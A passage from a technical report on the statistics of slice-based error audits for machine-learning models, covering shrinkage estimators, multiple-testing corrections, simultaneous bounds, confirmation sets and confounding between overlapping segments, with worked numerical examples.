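Most slice searches ignore slices below a minimum support. Pastor and colleagues give two reasons: small slices have noisy error rates, and a weakness matters more when it affects more of the data. The second reason doesn't apply if the team has promised every group a minimum standard.

A minimum segment size can exclude many small groups from an audit. One sample of 5,000 in Herlihy and colleagues' diabetes data includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, but only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Gender, age and race divide the sample into 32 groups. Eight of these have fewer than 10 records, and a minimum of 25 records would drop nearly half of the 32. Merging small groups into "other" can hide a group on which the model performs poorly, as it did with the rare job titles.

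A size limit also doesn't account for how strong the evidence is. In that example, the model was wrong on 12 of 15 records for one title. The interval for that error rate is 55% to 93%, far above the overall 10%, but a minimum of 25 records would remove the title from the results.

A minimum slice size makes most sense in an automatic search, where thousands of tiny slices would otherwise fill the list. It should not remove groups that the team chose in advance to check. If the team applies a minimum to those groups, it should count only the records that the error measure uses and name in the report any groups that fell below the minimum.

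### Shrinkage

A small segment's own records are not the only information about it. If the model is wrong 10% of the time overall and most segments are close to that, a rate of 20% on 50 records is probably partly bad luck. Shrinkage combines the two sources:

estimate = B × segment's rate + (1 − B) × overall rate

B = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

Here τ is the between-group standard deviation, which measures how much true error rates differ between segments. If τ is 5 percentage points and a segment has 10 errors in 50 records, the squared standard error is 0.0032 and τ² is 0.0025, so B is 0.44 and the estimate is 14.4%. The next table applies the same calculation to other segment sizes with an observed rate of 20%.

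| Records | Weight on the segment's own rate (B) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 11.4% |
| 50 | 0.44 | 14.4% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 17.6% |
| 500 | 0.89 | 18.9% |

The estimate for 50 records rises somewhat, to 15.8%, if the analyst calculates the standard error from the overall rate (0.1 × 0.9 / 50) instead of the segment's own rate.

The analyst can estimate τ, the standard deviation of the true rates, from the data. The variance of the observed rates minus the variance due to noise gives τ². If many segments of 50 records have observed rates with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, τ is √(6.5² − 4.2²), or about 5 points.

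Shrinkage usually brings estimates closer to the truth on average, but it can make the estimate for an unusual group much worse. Suppose the trained model's true error rate for one group is 30% and it makes 15 errors on that group's 50 records. The observed rate is exactly right, but the formula shrinks it to 17.5%, with an interval of about 10% to 25% that misses the truth. With τ at 5 points, a group 20 points above the average is almost impossible under the shrinkage model, so the formula attributes most of the gap to chance. The risk is greatest when the group is small and nearly all the other groups are alike, because their similarity makes τ small.

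Reporting the raw rate next to the shrunken one helps readers notice this. In the example, the raw rate's Wilson interval is 19% to 44%, which excludes the shrunken estimate of 17.5%. Such a conflict is a reason to collect more labels before drawing a conclusion.

### Borrowing from related groups

Pulling every group towards the overall average ignores what groups have in common. If a model does badly on older patients and on men, its error for older men is probably above average too. Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses this kind of pattern. It predicts each group's error rate as a sum:

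predicted rate = baseline + effect of race + effect of age + effect of gender + effect of this exact group + effects of explanatory variables

The explanatory variables describe the group's records, such as the average number of hospital visits in the past year. The method then chooses the effects that minimize

sum over groups of (observed rate − predicted rate)² / variance + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the effects

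The second part is a penalty that sets weakly supported effects to zero. The method returns the raw rates if the penalty's strength, λ, is zero, and gives every group the same rate if λ is very large. The researchers choose a value in between by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data and checking it on the rest. Because each group has its own effect, the model can represent a group that differs from all the others, but only if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. The method assumes that the raw rates are unbiased and that their errors are independent across groups. For the weights, it also assumes a common variance per record, but if that assumption is wrong, the estimates only become less efficient.

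To test the method, the researchers trained a readmission model on a quarter of the diabetes data. They treated the other 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from it. Across six performance measures, structured regression was much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups with 25 records or fewer. Two simpler kinds of shrinkage did about as well, though structured regression tended to be best for small groups and the kind of simple shrinkage described above was slightly better for large ones.

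Structured regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than those for the raw rates and contained the true value about as often as they should. Computing them correctly required a special resampling procedure, because ordinary intervals around a shrunken estimate are too narrow. Another method, which models the classifier's scores, had the narrowest intervals, but they missed the true value too often. The researchers tested structured regression only on the hospital and speech data, and they advise checking it again before using it on other kinds of data.

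*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also builds each group's error rate from a shared effect, an effect for each attribute and an effect for the exact group. It replaces the penalty with a normal distribution for each kind of effect and estimates how widely each kind varies. If error depends heavily on age and very little on sex, the estimate for women over 64 draws mainly on data from other people over 64. SureMap sets these spreads with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the method's squared error from the data it already has, so the team doesn't need to hold back any of its scarce labels for tuning.

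SureMap assumes that each group's raw rate is normally distributed around the true rate, with the same variance per record in every group. This assumption suits error rates better than measures with occasional very large values, such as squared error. On squared error, SureMap still did well but no longer beat the older methods.

SureMap was significantly more accurate than the raw rates, structured regression and a standard shrinkage method on the diabetes data and on *Adult*, where the model under test was a large language model. On speech recordings, it did about as well as standard shrinkage. Most of the benefit came from the shared effect and the effects of single attributes, and adding effects for pairs of attributes made little difference.

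The largest gains came from other organizations' data. Customers who use the same model can share their group error rates and record counts without sharing individual records. In one experiment, Khodak and colleagues trained an income model on Californian data and estimated its error rates by race, sex and age in 50 other US states and territories. With a tenth of the data, SureMap typically halved the average error of the estimates and improved them in all but two of the 50. Data from one other customer were enough to improve the estimates.

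SureMap returns a single estimate for each group, and the main experiments measure the accuracy of these estimates rather than the coverage of intervals. Khodak and colleagues warn that the estimates tend to understate differences between groups, which could make a model look fairer than it is. They call it extremely important to examine intervals too, and suggest using interval methods from regression. They also left out groups with fewer than 40 records in the full data, so the results don't show how well SureMap works for the smallest groups.

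### Using predictions for unlabelled records

Teams often have many more records than labels. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) combines shrinkage with information about the unlabelled records. The method needs an easily computed score for every record that helps predict whether the model got it right. A language model that grades conversations could provide one.

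The score first corrects each segment's raw rate:

corrected rate = raw rate + λ × (mean score of all records − mean score of labelled records)

Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of the labelled records in a segment. An automatic grader estimates the error rate at 16% for those records but 12% for the whole segment, so the labelled records were probably harder than the segment's average. If the weight on the grader's correction, λ, is 0.5, the corrected rate is 20% + 0.5 × (12% − 16%) = 18%. A regression on all the labelled data determines λ, which falls towards zero when the grader's scores are uninformative.

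The second step shrinks each segment's corrected rate towards the rate that a regression predicts from the segment's mean score, rather than towards the overall average. An extended version also uses a hierarchy of segments, so that the estimate for a type of algebra problem draws more on results from other mathematics problems than from reading comprehension.

The researchers tested this on 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. They already had answers from Microsoft's language model phi-4 to every question, but used its results on only 10% of them, about 27 per type. They repeated the experiment 100 times. The score in the next table is each question's past difficulty, the share of earlier models that answered it correctly.

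| Method | Typical error (points of accuracy) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 8.2 | 93.5% |
| Shrinkage towards the overall average | 8.0 | 94.1% |
| Correction by past difficulty, no shrinkage | 7.4 | 94.2% |
| Correction and shrinkage | 6.1 | 94.4% |
| Correction, shrinkage and hierarchy | 5.9 | 94.2% |

The full method reduced the typical error by 27%, whereas shrinkage alone reduced it by only 2%. Simple shrinkage does little when segments differ widely, so most of the improvement here came from the extra information, and the quality of that information matters. With the answers of one small earlier model as the score, the full method's error was 7.0 points. Using those answers without discounting them, with λ fixed at 1, gave an error of 10.5 points, which was worse than making no correction.

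The second test used 68,371 responses from various language models that their recipients had rated from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues used 10% of the ratings to estimate mean satisfaction in each of 63 segments. The raw averages had a typical error of 2.5 points. Using an automatic grader and facts such as the length of each response reduced this to 1.5 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true mean 94.3% of the time. In one sample, the intervals narrowed from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of segments with the least precise raw averages. The automatic grading cost about six dollars.

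The hierarchy helped on the benchmark but made the satisfaction estimates worse once the method used all the available facts about each response, so a team has to choose a version without knowing the true rates. Ordinary cross-validation compares each estimate with a few held-out labels, which are noisy themselves, and in the satisfaction test it overstated the chosen method's error fourfold. The researchers' corrected cross-validation subtracts that noise and came within 7% of the true error.

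The method relies on a random sample with known selection probabilities and treats each segment's raw rate as normally distributed, an approximation that is weakest in the smallest segments. When all the sampled answers in a type were right or all were wrong, the estimated variance was zero, and the researchers left that type out of the scoring. Their intervals describe the average over a fixed set of questions or conversations, so an audit that predicts errors on future customers needs wider intervals.

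### Synthetic test records

Another option is to generate artificial records for the small group. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on the evaluation set, use it to produce many labelled records for each small group, and measure the original model's performance on them. This can reduce noise, even though it adds no new observations, because the generator learns relationships between variables from the whole dataset and applies them to groups with few records.

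The researchers tested the method on five medical and financial datasets, comparing its estimates with performance on a large set of unseen real records. For intersections of two variables, its estimates had an average error 41% lower than estimates from the real evaluation records alone. To get intervals, they trained several generators and measured how much the results varied. With five or ten generators, the intervals were narrower than those from resampling the real data and contained the true value more often.

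The risk is similar to that of shrinkage but harder to see. If a variable predicts the outcome differently in the small group, a generator trained mainly on the majority may produce records without that difference. The model would then look better on the artificial group than on the real one. Training several generators may not reveal the mistake, because they all learn from the same few real records. van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail with very few records and that generators are hard to train and tune. They scored only intersections with at least 100 records, so their results don't support using the method on a group of 10. Reports should show synthetic results separately, next to the number of real records behind them.

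### Labelling more records from the segment

The most direct remedy is to label more real records. A team with 50 labelled records in a suspect segment needs about 266 more to reach the 316 in the earlier calculation. The team collects these labels to measure the error rather than to train the model.

The team should draw the records at random from the segment. People often review conversations that drew a complaint or an automatic flag, and these contain more errors than usual. Kawano and colleagues simulated this problem using the satisfaction ratings, sampling rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others. The estimates were too low. Adding labels narrowed the intervals but didn't reduce the bias, so the intervals contained the true value less and less often. Correcting the estimates with an automatic grader didn't remove the bias either.

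The team can oversample flagged records if it knows each record's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Suppose a segment has 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are flagged. The model is wrong on 40% of the flagged conversations and 10% of the others, so its true error rate is 13%. If the team labels 50 of each, it will find about 20 errors in the flagged group and 5 in the other, for an unweighted error rate of 25%. But each labelled conversation represents 2 conversations in the flagged group and 18 in the other. The weighted estimate is (20 × 2 + 5 × 18) / 1,000 = 13%. The team needs the same weights when it adds the new labels to the evaluation set and recalculates the overall error rate.

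The team should also decide in advance how many new records to label. If it checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as the gap becomes significant, it will report too many gaps that are due to chance. If the segment has only 50 records in total, there are none left to label. The team must then wait for new cases or find records elsewhere, and report the wide interval until it has them.

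## Testing many segments without being misled

Suppose an analyst divides 2,000 evaluation records into 20 separate segments of 100, and the model's true error rate is 10% in all of them. The observed rates will still differ because the standard error for 100 records is 3 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will average about 16%. If the analyst tests each segment at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. (With an exact one-sided test, the chance is 56%, because errors come in whole numbers and the test's cutoff of 16 errors is reached by chance only 4% of the time.) Chung and colleagues calculate that even eight tests produce a false alarm 34% of the time, and an automatic search can run thousands of tests.

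### False discoveries and inflated estimates

A false discovery is a slice that the analyst reports as weak although its high error arose by chance. A slice that really is weak can also mislead, because when the analyst picks it for its high measured error, that measurement usually overstates the true error. Suppose a slice of 100 records has a true error rate of 15%, and the analyst reports it only if it has at least 16 errors. This happens in 43% of samples, and the observed error rate in those samples averages 18.3%.

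A stricter test reduces false discoveries but makes the exaggeration worse. If the analyst requires 20 errors, the chance of a false alarm among 20 sound segments falls to 4%. The segment with a true rate of 15% now passes only 11% of the time, and its observed rate averages 21.4% when it does.

Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, correct for it in clinical trials where researchers search for a group of patients whom a treatment harms. Two variables with four cut-points each give up to 136 candidate groups. The method adds random variation to all the candidates' estimates at once, as a new sample would, then picks the most extreme group again. The added variation in the winner is positive on average, so the method subtracts an estimate of this bias from the reported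 effect. The method is designed for treatment effects, so an analyst would have to adapt it to model errors.

### Why summary measures exaggerate gaps

Reports often reduce many segments to one figure, such as the difference between the highest and lowest error rates. Chance inflates this figure as well. Among the 20 sound segments, the lowest rate averages about 5% and the highest about 16%, so a model with no real differences between these segments appears to have a gap of 11 points.

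Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined five summary measures from research papers and software tools, along with the variance between groups. All six were too high on average. For the variance, they give the exact amount:

expected observed variance = true variance + mean squared standard error of the groups

In the example, the true variance is zero, but the observed variance averages 0.03², or 0.0009. This overestimate grows when the same people are split into more groups. A model's performance could therefore seem to vary more across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if the true variation is the same.

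Subtracting the mean squared standard error corrects the estimate, as it did when estimating τ for shrinkage. Intervals need a second correction when analysts compute them by bootstrapping, as they often do. Bootstrapping means drawing records from the sample with replacement and recalculating the figure many times, and each redraw adds noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical accuracy, so the true variance was zero. The usual 95% bootstrap intervals never contained zero, even after the first correction. Once they also subtracted the resampling noise, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time. When accuracy did differ between groups, the second correction raised coverage from 60%–68% to 93%–95%.

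On the *Adult* income data, the uncorrected intervals showed clear variation in the true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups. With both corrections, the intervals included zero, though some groups had very few people.

*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) examines additional classification measures and warns that differences in sample size can hide gaps as well as exaggerate them. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), one model's gap in error rates on the COMPAS reoffending data was 1.000, the largest possible, but fell to 0.296 when the small groups were excluded. Excluding them makes the figure more stable, but as Lum and colleagues point out, it can leave already marginalized people out of the analysis.

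### Four corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose a search tests eight slices, from largest to smallest. Each p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the slice were no worse than its counterpart. Six of the eight p-values are below 0.05. The table shows which slices you would report under each correction.

| Slice | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Alpha-investing |
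|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012 | – | – | Report | Report |
| B | 0.001 | Report | Report | Report | Report |
| C | 0.030 | – | – | Report | Report |
| D | 0.007 | – | Report | Report | Report |
| E | 0.310 | – | – | – | – |
| F | 0.026 | – | – | Report | Not tested |
| G | 0.040 | – | – | – | Not tested |
| H | 0.620 | – | – | – | Not tested |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of one or more false discoveries in the list at or below 5%. With eight tests, the limit is 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625, and only slice B meets it.

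Holm's method gives the same guarantee but can identify more slices as significant. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / 8, the second with 0.05 / 7, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Slice D passes because its p-value of 0.007 is below 0.05 / 7, or about 0.0071. Slice A then fails because its p-value of 0.012 is above 0.05 / 6, or about 0.0083.

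The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported slices that are false positives, averaged over repeated audits. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to flag groups of people for whom a model performs unusually. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1 × 0.05 / 8, the second with 2 × 0.05 / 8, and so on. Here, the fifth is the last to meet its limit, since 0.030 is below 0.03125. The analyst reports all five slices, including slice F, even though its p-value of 0.026 is above its own limit of 0.025.

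Alpha-investing treats the error allowance as a budget. In the standard version, a test at level a reduces the budget by a / (1 − a) if it fails and adds a reward if it succeeds. Suppose the budget starts at 0.05, each success adds 0.05, and the analyst risks the whole budget on every test. The first test is then at a level of 0.048. The tests on slices A, B, C and D succeed, which raises the budget to 0.25 and the level to 0.20. The test on slice E fails and uses up the budget, so the analyst can't test the remaining three slices. If the analyst had tested E first, the search would have ended without finding any slices.

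Alpha-investing limits the ratio of the expected number of false discoveries to the expected number of all discoveries. The standard version adds a constant to the denominator because the ratio would otherwise be 1 whenever no slice was truly weak.

Chung and colleagues chose alpha-investing for Slice Finder because their search doesn't know in advance how many slices it will test. A user can ask for more slices or change the minimum effect size halfway through, whereas Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg need the total number of tests. Staking the whole budget also suits their search order, which begins with large slices. Gaps are easier to establish in these, so early successes can replenish the budget for later tests. On *Adult*, the researchers report slightly more accurate slices with alpha-investing than with Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg. But the paper is inconsistent about whether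 Bonferroni gave more or fewer false discoveries, so the stronger argument for alpha-investing is that it works in an interactive search.

If the list of slices is fixed, Benjamini-Hochberg suits an internal list of leads that someone will check. Holm is better when a single false claim would be harmful, for example in a published statement that a model fails a particular group.

### Do size limits make corrections unnecessary?

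SliceLine does not correct for the number of slices it searches. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the method returns a short list, usually sets a large minimum slice size, and leaves a person to inspect the results with the help of statistical tests.

The size limit removes none of the 20 sound segments in the example, because each has 100 records and the default minimum for 2,000 records is 32. SliceLine's score gives more protection, but how much depends on the weight. At a weight of 0.95, a segment with a twentieth of the records must have more than twice the average error rate to score above zero. The chance that any of the 20 segments scores above zero is about 2%. But at this weight, SliceLine would also miss a segment more than half the time if its true error rate were 20%.

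At a weight of 0.99, a segment needs only about 1.2 times the average error rate to qualify, or 12 errors in 100. About six of the 20 sound segments would qualify, and the default list would show the worst four. Keeping the list short doesn't help, because it selects the segments whose error rates chance has inflated most. Inspecting the segments doesn't protect much by itself either, because people can think of a plausible reason for almost any weak group.

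The argument is much stronger for very large datasets. One of the census datasets that Sagadeeva and Boehm searched has about 2.5 million records, so the default minimum slice size was about 24,600. At that size, the standard error of a 10% error rate is 0.2 points, compared with 5.3 points at the minimum of 32 records. Even the most extreme of thousands of slices with 24,600 records would have a measured error rate only about a point too high.

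### A permutation test for any measure

A correction for multiple testing is reliable only if the original p-values are. For measures such as AUROC, Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox, meval, calculates p-values by shuffling group labels. It first divides the difference in performance between a group and its comparison group by the estimated standard error of that difference. It then shuffles the group labels among the records, which breaks any link between group and performance, and recalculates the ratio. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a ratio at least as large as the original.

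Dividing the difference between the two groups by its standard error is called studentization. Shuffling mixes the groups, so both end up with similar variation in their results. If the smaller group's results really vary more, the plain difference will vary more across real samples than across shuffled ones, and the test will raise too many false alarms. Studentization corrects for this in large samples, but it can be slow because each shuffle needs its own standard error. The toolbox uses a formula for the standard error where one exists and otherwise bootstraps every shuffle.

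Meval then applies Holm's correction, which remains valid when groups overlap. The correction requires enough shuffles to produce very small p-values. With 20 groups and the 1% level used in the paper's case studies, the smallest p-value must be 0.0005 or less for any group's result to be significant. An analyst who counts the real arrangement as one of the shuffles needs at least 1,999 more to get a p-value that low.

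Comparing every pair among 20 groups would take 190 tests, so meval makes one comparison for each group. It compares women under 25, for example, with men aged 25 or over, leaving out older women and younger men, whereas a slice is usually compared with everyone outside it. If a model does badly on women of all ages, meval's comparison will show a gap for women under 25 even though age makes no difference. Comparing them with everyone else would reduce the gap, because that group includes older women, but it wouldn't separate the effects of age and sex either.

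### Bounds that hold for every slice at once

Ordinary 95% confidence intervals show how large a gap might be, which p-values do not. But across 20 independent segments, at least one interval will miss the true value 64% of the time. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a way to construct bounds that are all correct at once in 95% of large samples.

They bootstrap the whole evaluation set. In each resample, they measure how far every slice's gap has moved from its original value, rescale the movements to allow for slice size, and keep the largest. The 95th percentile of these largest movements, t, sets the margin for all the slices:

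lower bound on the gap = observed gap − t × s / √w

Here s is the standard deviation of the losses in the whole dataset, and w is the slice's share of the records. The formula applies to slices above a chosen share, such as 1%. Below that share, the margin grows much faster, so the bounds for very small slices are of little use.

Because the analyst resamples whole records, the method accounts for overlap between slices. The analyst can also choose a slice after seeing all the results, and its bound stays valid as long as the slice was in the original family. In one example, a model gave ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès used 4,000 records to check 1,275 intervals of a predictor variable that runs from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1.

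The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In a simulation with a 90% target, all the bounds held at once in 81% of trials with 200 records and in 88% of trials with 1,600.

To flag weak groups, Cherian and Candès use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false assurance that a group is fine. They prove that the procedure works for large samples, even if groups overlap, when the loss is 0 or 1 and the overall rate is known. They applied it to 6,781 defendants in the COMPAS data, looking for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than five points above average. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, the procedure flagged nearly every group under 25.

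Testing for a gap of more than five points, rather than for any gap at all, also prevents many false alarms. In the example of 20 sound segments, a segment needs at least 22 errors in 100 to show at the 5% level that its true error rate is above 15%. The chance that any of the 20 has that many is 0.6%, even without correcting for the number of tests. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops one test of this kind for formal findings and a more sensitive one for early warnings. The second test misses fewer real problems but raises more false alarms when the gap is near the tolerance, which is five points here.

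### Decoys in an audit of a language model

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) directly estimates how many false patterns a search would produce. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of test questions, such as whether a question is long. It splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set, which correspond to this report's evaluation and confirmation sets. On the discovery set, it calculates the difference in error rate between questions with and without each property.

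It then makes decoys. To make one, JANUS picks a property at random and shuffles its yes and no values among the questions, keeping the number of each the same. The errors stay where they were, so any difference for a decoy is due to chance. JANUS uses the decoys to estimate what share of the real properties above a given threshold are false:

estimated false share = number of real properties × share of decoys that pass / number of real properties that pass

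If six of 10 properties and 12 of 200 decoys (6%) pass a threshold, the estimated share of false positives among the six properties is 10 × 0.06 / 6 = 10%. JANUS chooses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. It then confirms a property only if the difference on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

The researchers audited Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions. For the first, they wrote documents full of linked tables and made some questions harder by requiring more lookups. The other two came from the public benchmarks MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long texts. The researchers could use only some of the shorter texts in LongBench v2.

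| Test | Questions | Overall error rate | Properties tested | Confirmed by JANUS | Error rate in SliceLine's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 36% | 10 | 6 | 88% to 95% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 44% | 7 | 0 | 55% to 57% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 51% | 41 | 0 | 85% to 93% |

On the linked tables, the model was wrong on 65% of questions that needed the longer chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. Five of the six confirmed properties involved this chain, so they amount to one main finding. The sixth was that the necessary rows came late in their tables, and questions with this property had a lower error rate.

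SliceLine found groups with high error rates in all three tests, including the two where JANUS confirmed nothing. In one LongBench group, with a 93% error rate, the examples had shorter texts, questions that shared many words with the text, and few names. SliceLine searched combinations of properties, including some that JANUS had excluded, so the two methods did not test the same candidates. JANUS's results therefore don't show that SliceLine's groups were false.

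A separate analysis of LongBench, with a different split, shows more directly how selection inflates a result. Of 34 properties, 20 had a difference of at least 10 points on the discovery set. Only one passed a decoy threshold, and its difference shrank from 36 points on the discovery set to 5 on the holdout set.

JANUS can easily miss real patterns in samples this small. In simulations, it confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. For it to confirm a difference 80% of the time, the difference had to be about 37 points with the sample sizes of the first two tests and 47 points with LongBench's sample size.

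The decoys also did not improve on standard methods. Exact permutation tests with Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six properties on the linked tables and none on the benchmarks. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the LongBench errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of repeats, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini-Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to about 4%. Permutation tests with Benjamini-Hochberg are therefore the better choice for a fixed list of yes-or-no properties.

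### What a confirmation set costs

The simplest safeguard is to use a confirmation set to test the slices that the search found. In the example of 20 sound segments, the worst segment's error rate averages 16% on the evaluation set but 10% on fresh records. A single test on those fresh records has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how many slices the search covered. Cherian and Candès recommend the same approach when there are too many possible slices to list. The analyst fits a tree to one part of the data, then uses the other part to test the groups the tree produces.

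The analyst still has to correct for the number of slices tested on the confirmation set, but that number is usually far smaller than the number searched. The next table extends the earlier calculation of 316 records, using a Bonferroni correction. It shows how many records a slice needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true error rate of 15% against an overall rate of 10%.

| Slices tested | Records needed in the slice |
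|---|---|
| 1 | 316 |
| 5 | 461 |
| 20 | 583 |
| 1,000 | 921 |

Suppose an analyst searches 1,000 slices and takes the five worst to the confirmation set. Each needs 461 records, so a slice with 1% of the data requires a confirmation set of about 46,100 records. If the evaluation set is the same size, the slice has about 922 records across the two sets, almost exactly what it would need if the analyst tested all 1,000 slices on undivided data. Splitting the data is somewhat more likely to miss a weak slice, because the slice must first rank among the worst five, but it provides an error estimate that selection has not inflated.

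Splitting the data is harder to justify for 20 segments fixed in advance. Testing them all without a split takes 583 records per segment, and Holm's method needs no more than that. A team with few labels may do better to test on all its records and treat the worst segment's measured error rate as probably an overestimate.

### Writing the plan down

A written plan keeps the analyst from adjusting the slices or tests to suit the results. Before the search, the team should record the model version, the loss, the rule for splitting the records, the variables and how to cut them, the minimum slice size, and the maximum number of slices it will take forward. Repantis and colleagues set most of their numeric cut-offs on the benchmarks at the median of the discovery questions, which they could calculate without looking at the errors. The plan should also list any group the team intends to check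 regardless of what the search finds.

After the search, but before anyone looks at the errors in the confirmation set, the team records the exact slices and tests. For the telephone company, an entry might read: "We will compare customers in months 11 to 15 with all others, and we expect them to have a higher error rate. This is one of five slices we will test, using a Holm correction at 5%. The smallest gap worth acting on is 5 points." Someone who did not run the search can keep the confirmation labels until the entry is complete.

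The team then reports the error rate and interval from the confirmation set for every slice on the list. It lists any slice that fails the test as unconfirmed and tests it again when new labels are available.

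## Untangling overlapping segments

A confirmation set can show that the model's weakness on each of two segments is real, but not that the two weaknesses are separate. Every record falls in one segment of each variable, so if the model is wrong about a married man of 40, that error counts in the tables for age, marital status and sex. Errors can therefore be added across the segments of one variable, but adding them across segments of different variables can count the same error more than once.

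Chung and colleagues list the top three slices that Slice Finder reported on the *Adult* income data as 14,065 people married to a civilian spouse (effect size 0.58), 12,463 husbands (0.52) and 1,406 wives (0.46). Their sizes add up to 27,934, or 93% of the roughly 30,000 people in the data, but that total is misleading. The husbands and wives together number 13,869, only 196 fewer than the married people, and nearly all of them are almost certainly in the married slice too. The three slices are therefore largely one finding about less than half of the data.

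Slice Finder's rule against extending reported slices doesn't prevent this overlap because it applies to the slices' conditions rather than their records. "Husband" is a value of a different variable from "married", so the "husband" slice stays on the list. Chung and colleagues allow such overlaps and leave merging slices to future work. Ackerman and colleagues also leave open whether and how to combine overlapping slices.

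Marriage may also explain much of the gap between men and women. The model's loss is nearly twice as high for men, but about 62% of the men are husbands and only 14% of the women are wives. The model also does badly on wives, which suggests that marriage matters more than sex. To check, the analyst would compare the model's loss for married and unmarried people of each sex.

### How a harmless segment comes to look weak

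Suppose an evaluation set has 1,000 records and two yes-or-no variables, A and B. The model is wrong on 30% of the 200 records where A holds and on 10% of the other 800. B has no effect on the errors, but it usually occurs with A. It holds for 160 of the 200 records with A and for 40 of the other 800.

| Segment | Records | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds | 200 | 60 | 30% | 43% |
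| A does not hold | 800 | 80 | 10% | 57% |
| B holds | 200 | 52 | 26% | 37% |
| B does not hold | 800 | 88 | 11% | 63% |

B looks almost as bad as A because of confounding, meaning that the gap for B comes from a different variable that tends to occur with it. Correcting for many tests doesn't help, because the gap isn't due to chance. It is 15 percentage points, more than four standard errors, and would probably appear again in a confirmation set.

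The two weak segments, A and B, together contain 64 of the model's 140 errors, or 46%. Adding their separate totals gives 112 errors, or 80%, because it counts the 48 errors in both segments twice. Adding their excess errors would also overstate the problem. A has 40 more errors than it would have at its counterpart's rate, and B has 30 more, but fixing the problem with A would remove both excesses.

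A two-way table separates the variables:

| | B holds | B does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 48 of 160 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| A does not hold | 4 of 40 (10%) | 76 of 760 (10%) |

The error rate is the same across each row, so B makes no difference once A is fixed. A still adds 20 percentage points within each column, where B is fixed. Records with B had a 26% error rate because 80% of them also had A (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%).

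Two of the cells have only 40 records, so we can't conclude from the table that B has no effect. The 95% interval for B's effect, with A held fixed, extends about eight points either side of zero. That rules out the original 15-point gap but not a difference of a few points.

### When a cell is nearly empty

Now suppose B holds for 196 of the 200 records with A and for only 4 of the other 800. The expected error rates are 30% with A and 10% without it, and 29.6% with B and 10.1% without it. Only eight records have one condition without the other, four of each kind. If the model is wrong on one of the four records with A but not B, the Wilson interval for the error rate in that group runs from 5% to 70%. These records are too few to determine whether the errors are associated with A, with B or with the combination.

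The analyst should then report A and B as one finding and say that too few records separate them. The most useful new labels would come from the two small cells, since another thousand records with both conditions would not help separate A from B. More data cannot fill a cell that is empty by definition, such as husbands who have never married.

The reweighted comparison that Pfohl and colleagues recommend can hide this problem. If hardly anyone outside the group has similar values, the reweighted population consists almost entirely of the group itself, so the gap disappears whatever its cause. An alternative is to compare the groups only at values that occur in both, but here that might leave very few records.

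### Regressing the loss on several variables

Two-way tables soon become impractical. Ten yes-or-no variables have 45 pairs, and a table of all ten at once has 1,024 cells. A regression can estimate the effect of each variable while holding the others fixed. In the example with 160 shared records, it gives

expected error rate = 10% + 20 points if A holds + 0 points if B holds

A regression still needs records that separate the variables. With only eight such records, it would return an estimate for B, but the 95% interval would extend more than 20 points in each direction.

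In *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) measured how often confounding produces a false finding. They simulated speech recognition errors for two groups with 5,000 utterances each. The group itself had no effect, but a second factor raised the expected number of errors by about 11%. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and counted how often a method found a significant difference between the groups.

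| Share of utterances with the second factor | False findings, plain comparison | False findings, regression |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in both groups | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 60% and 40% | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| 70% and 30% | 29.8% | 5.4% |
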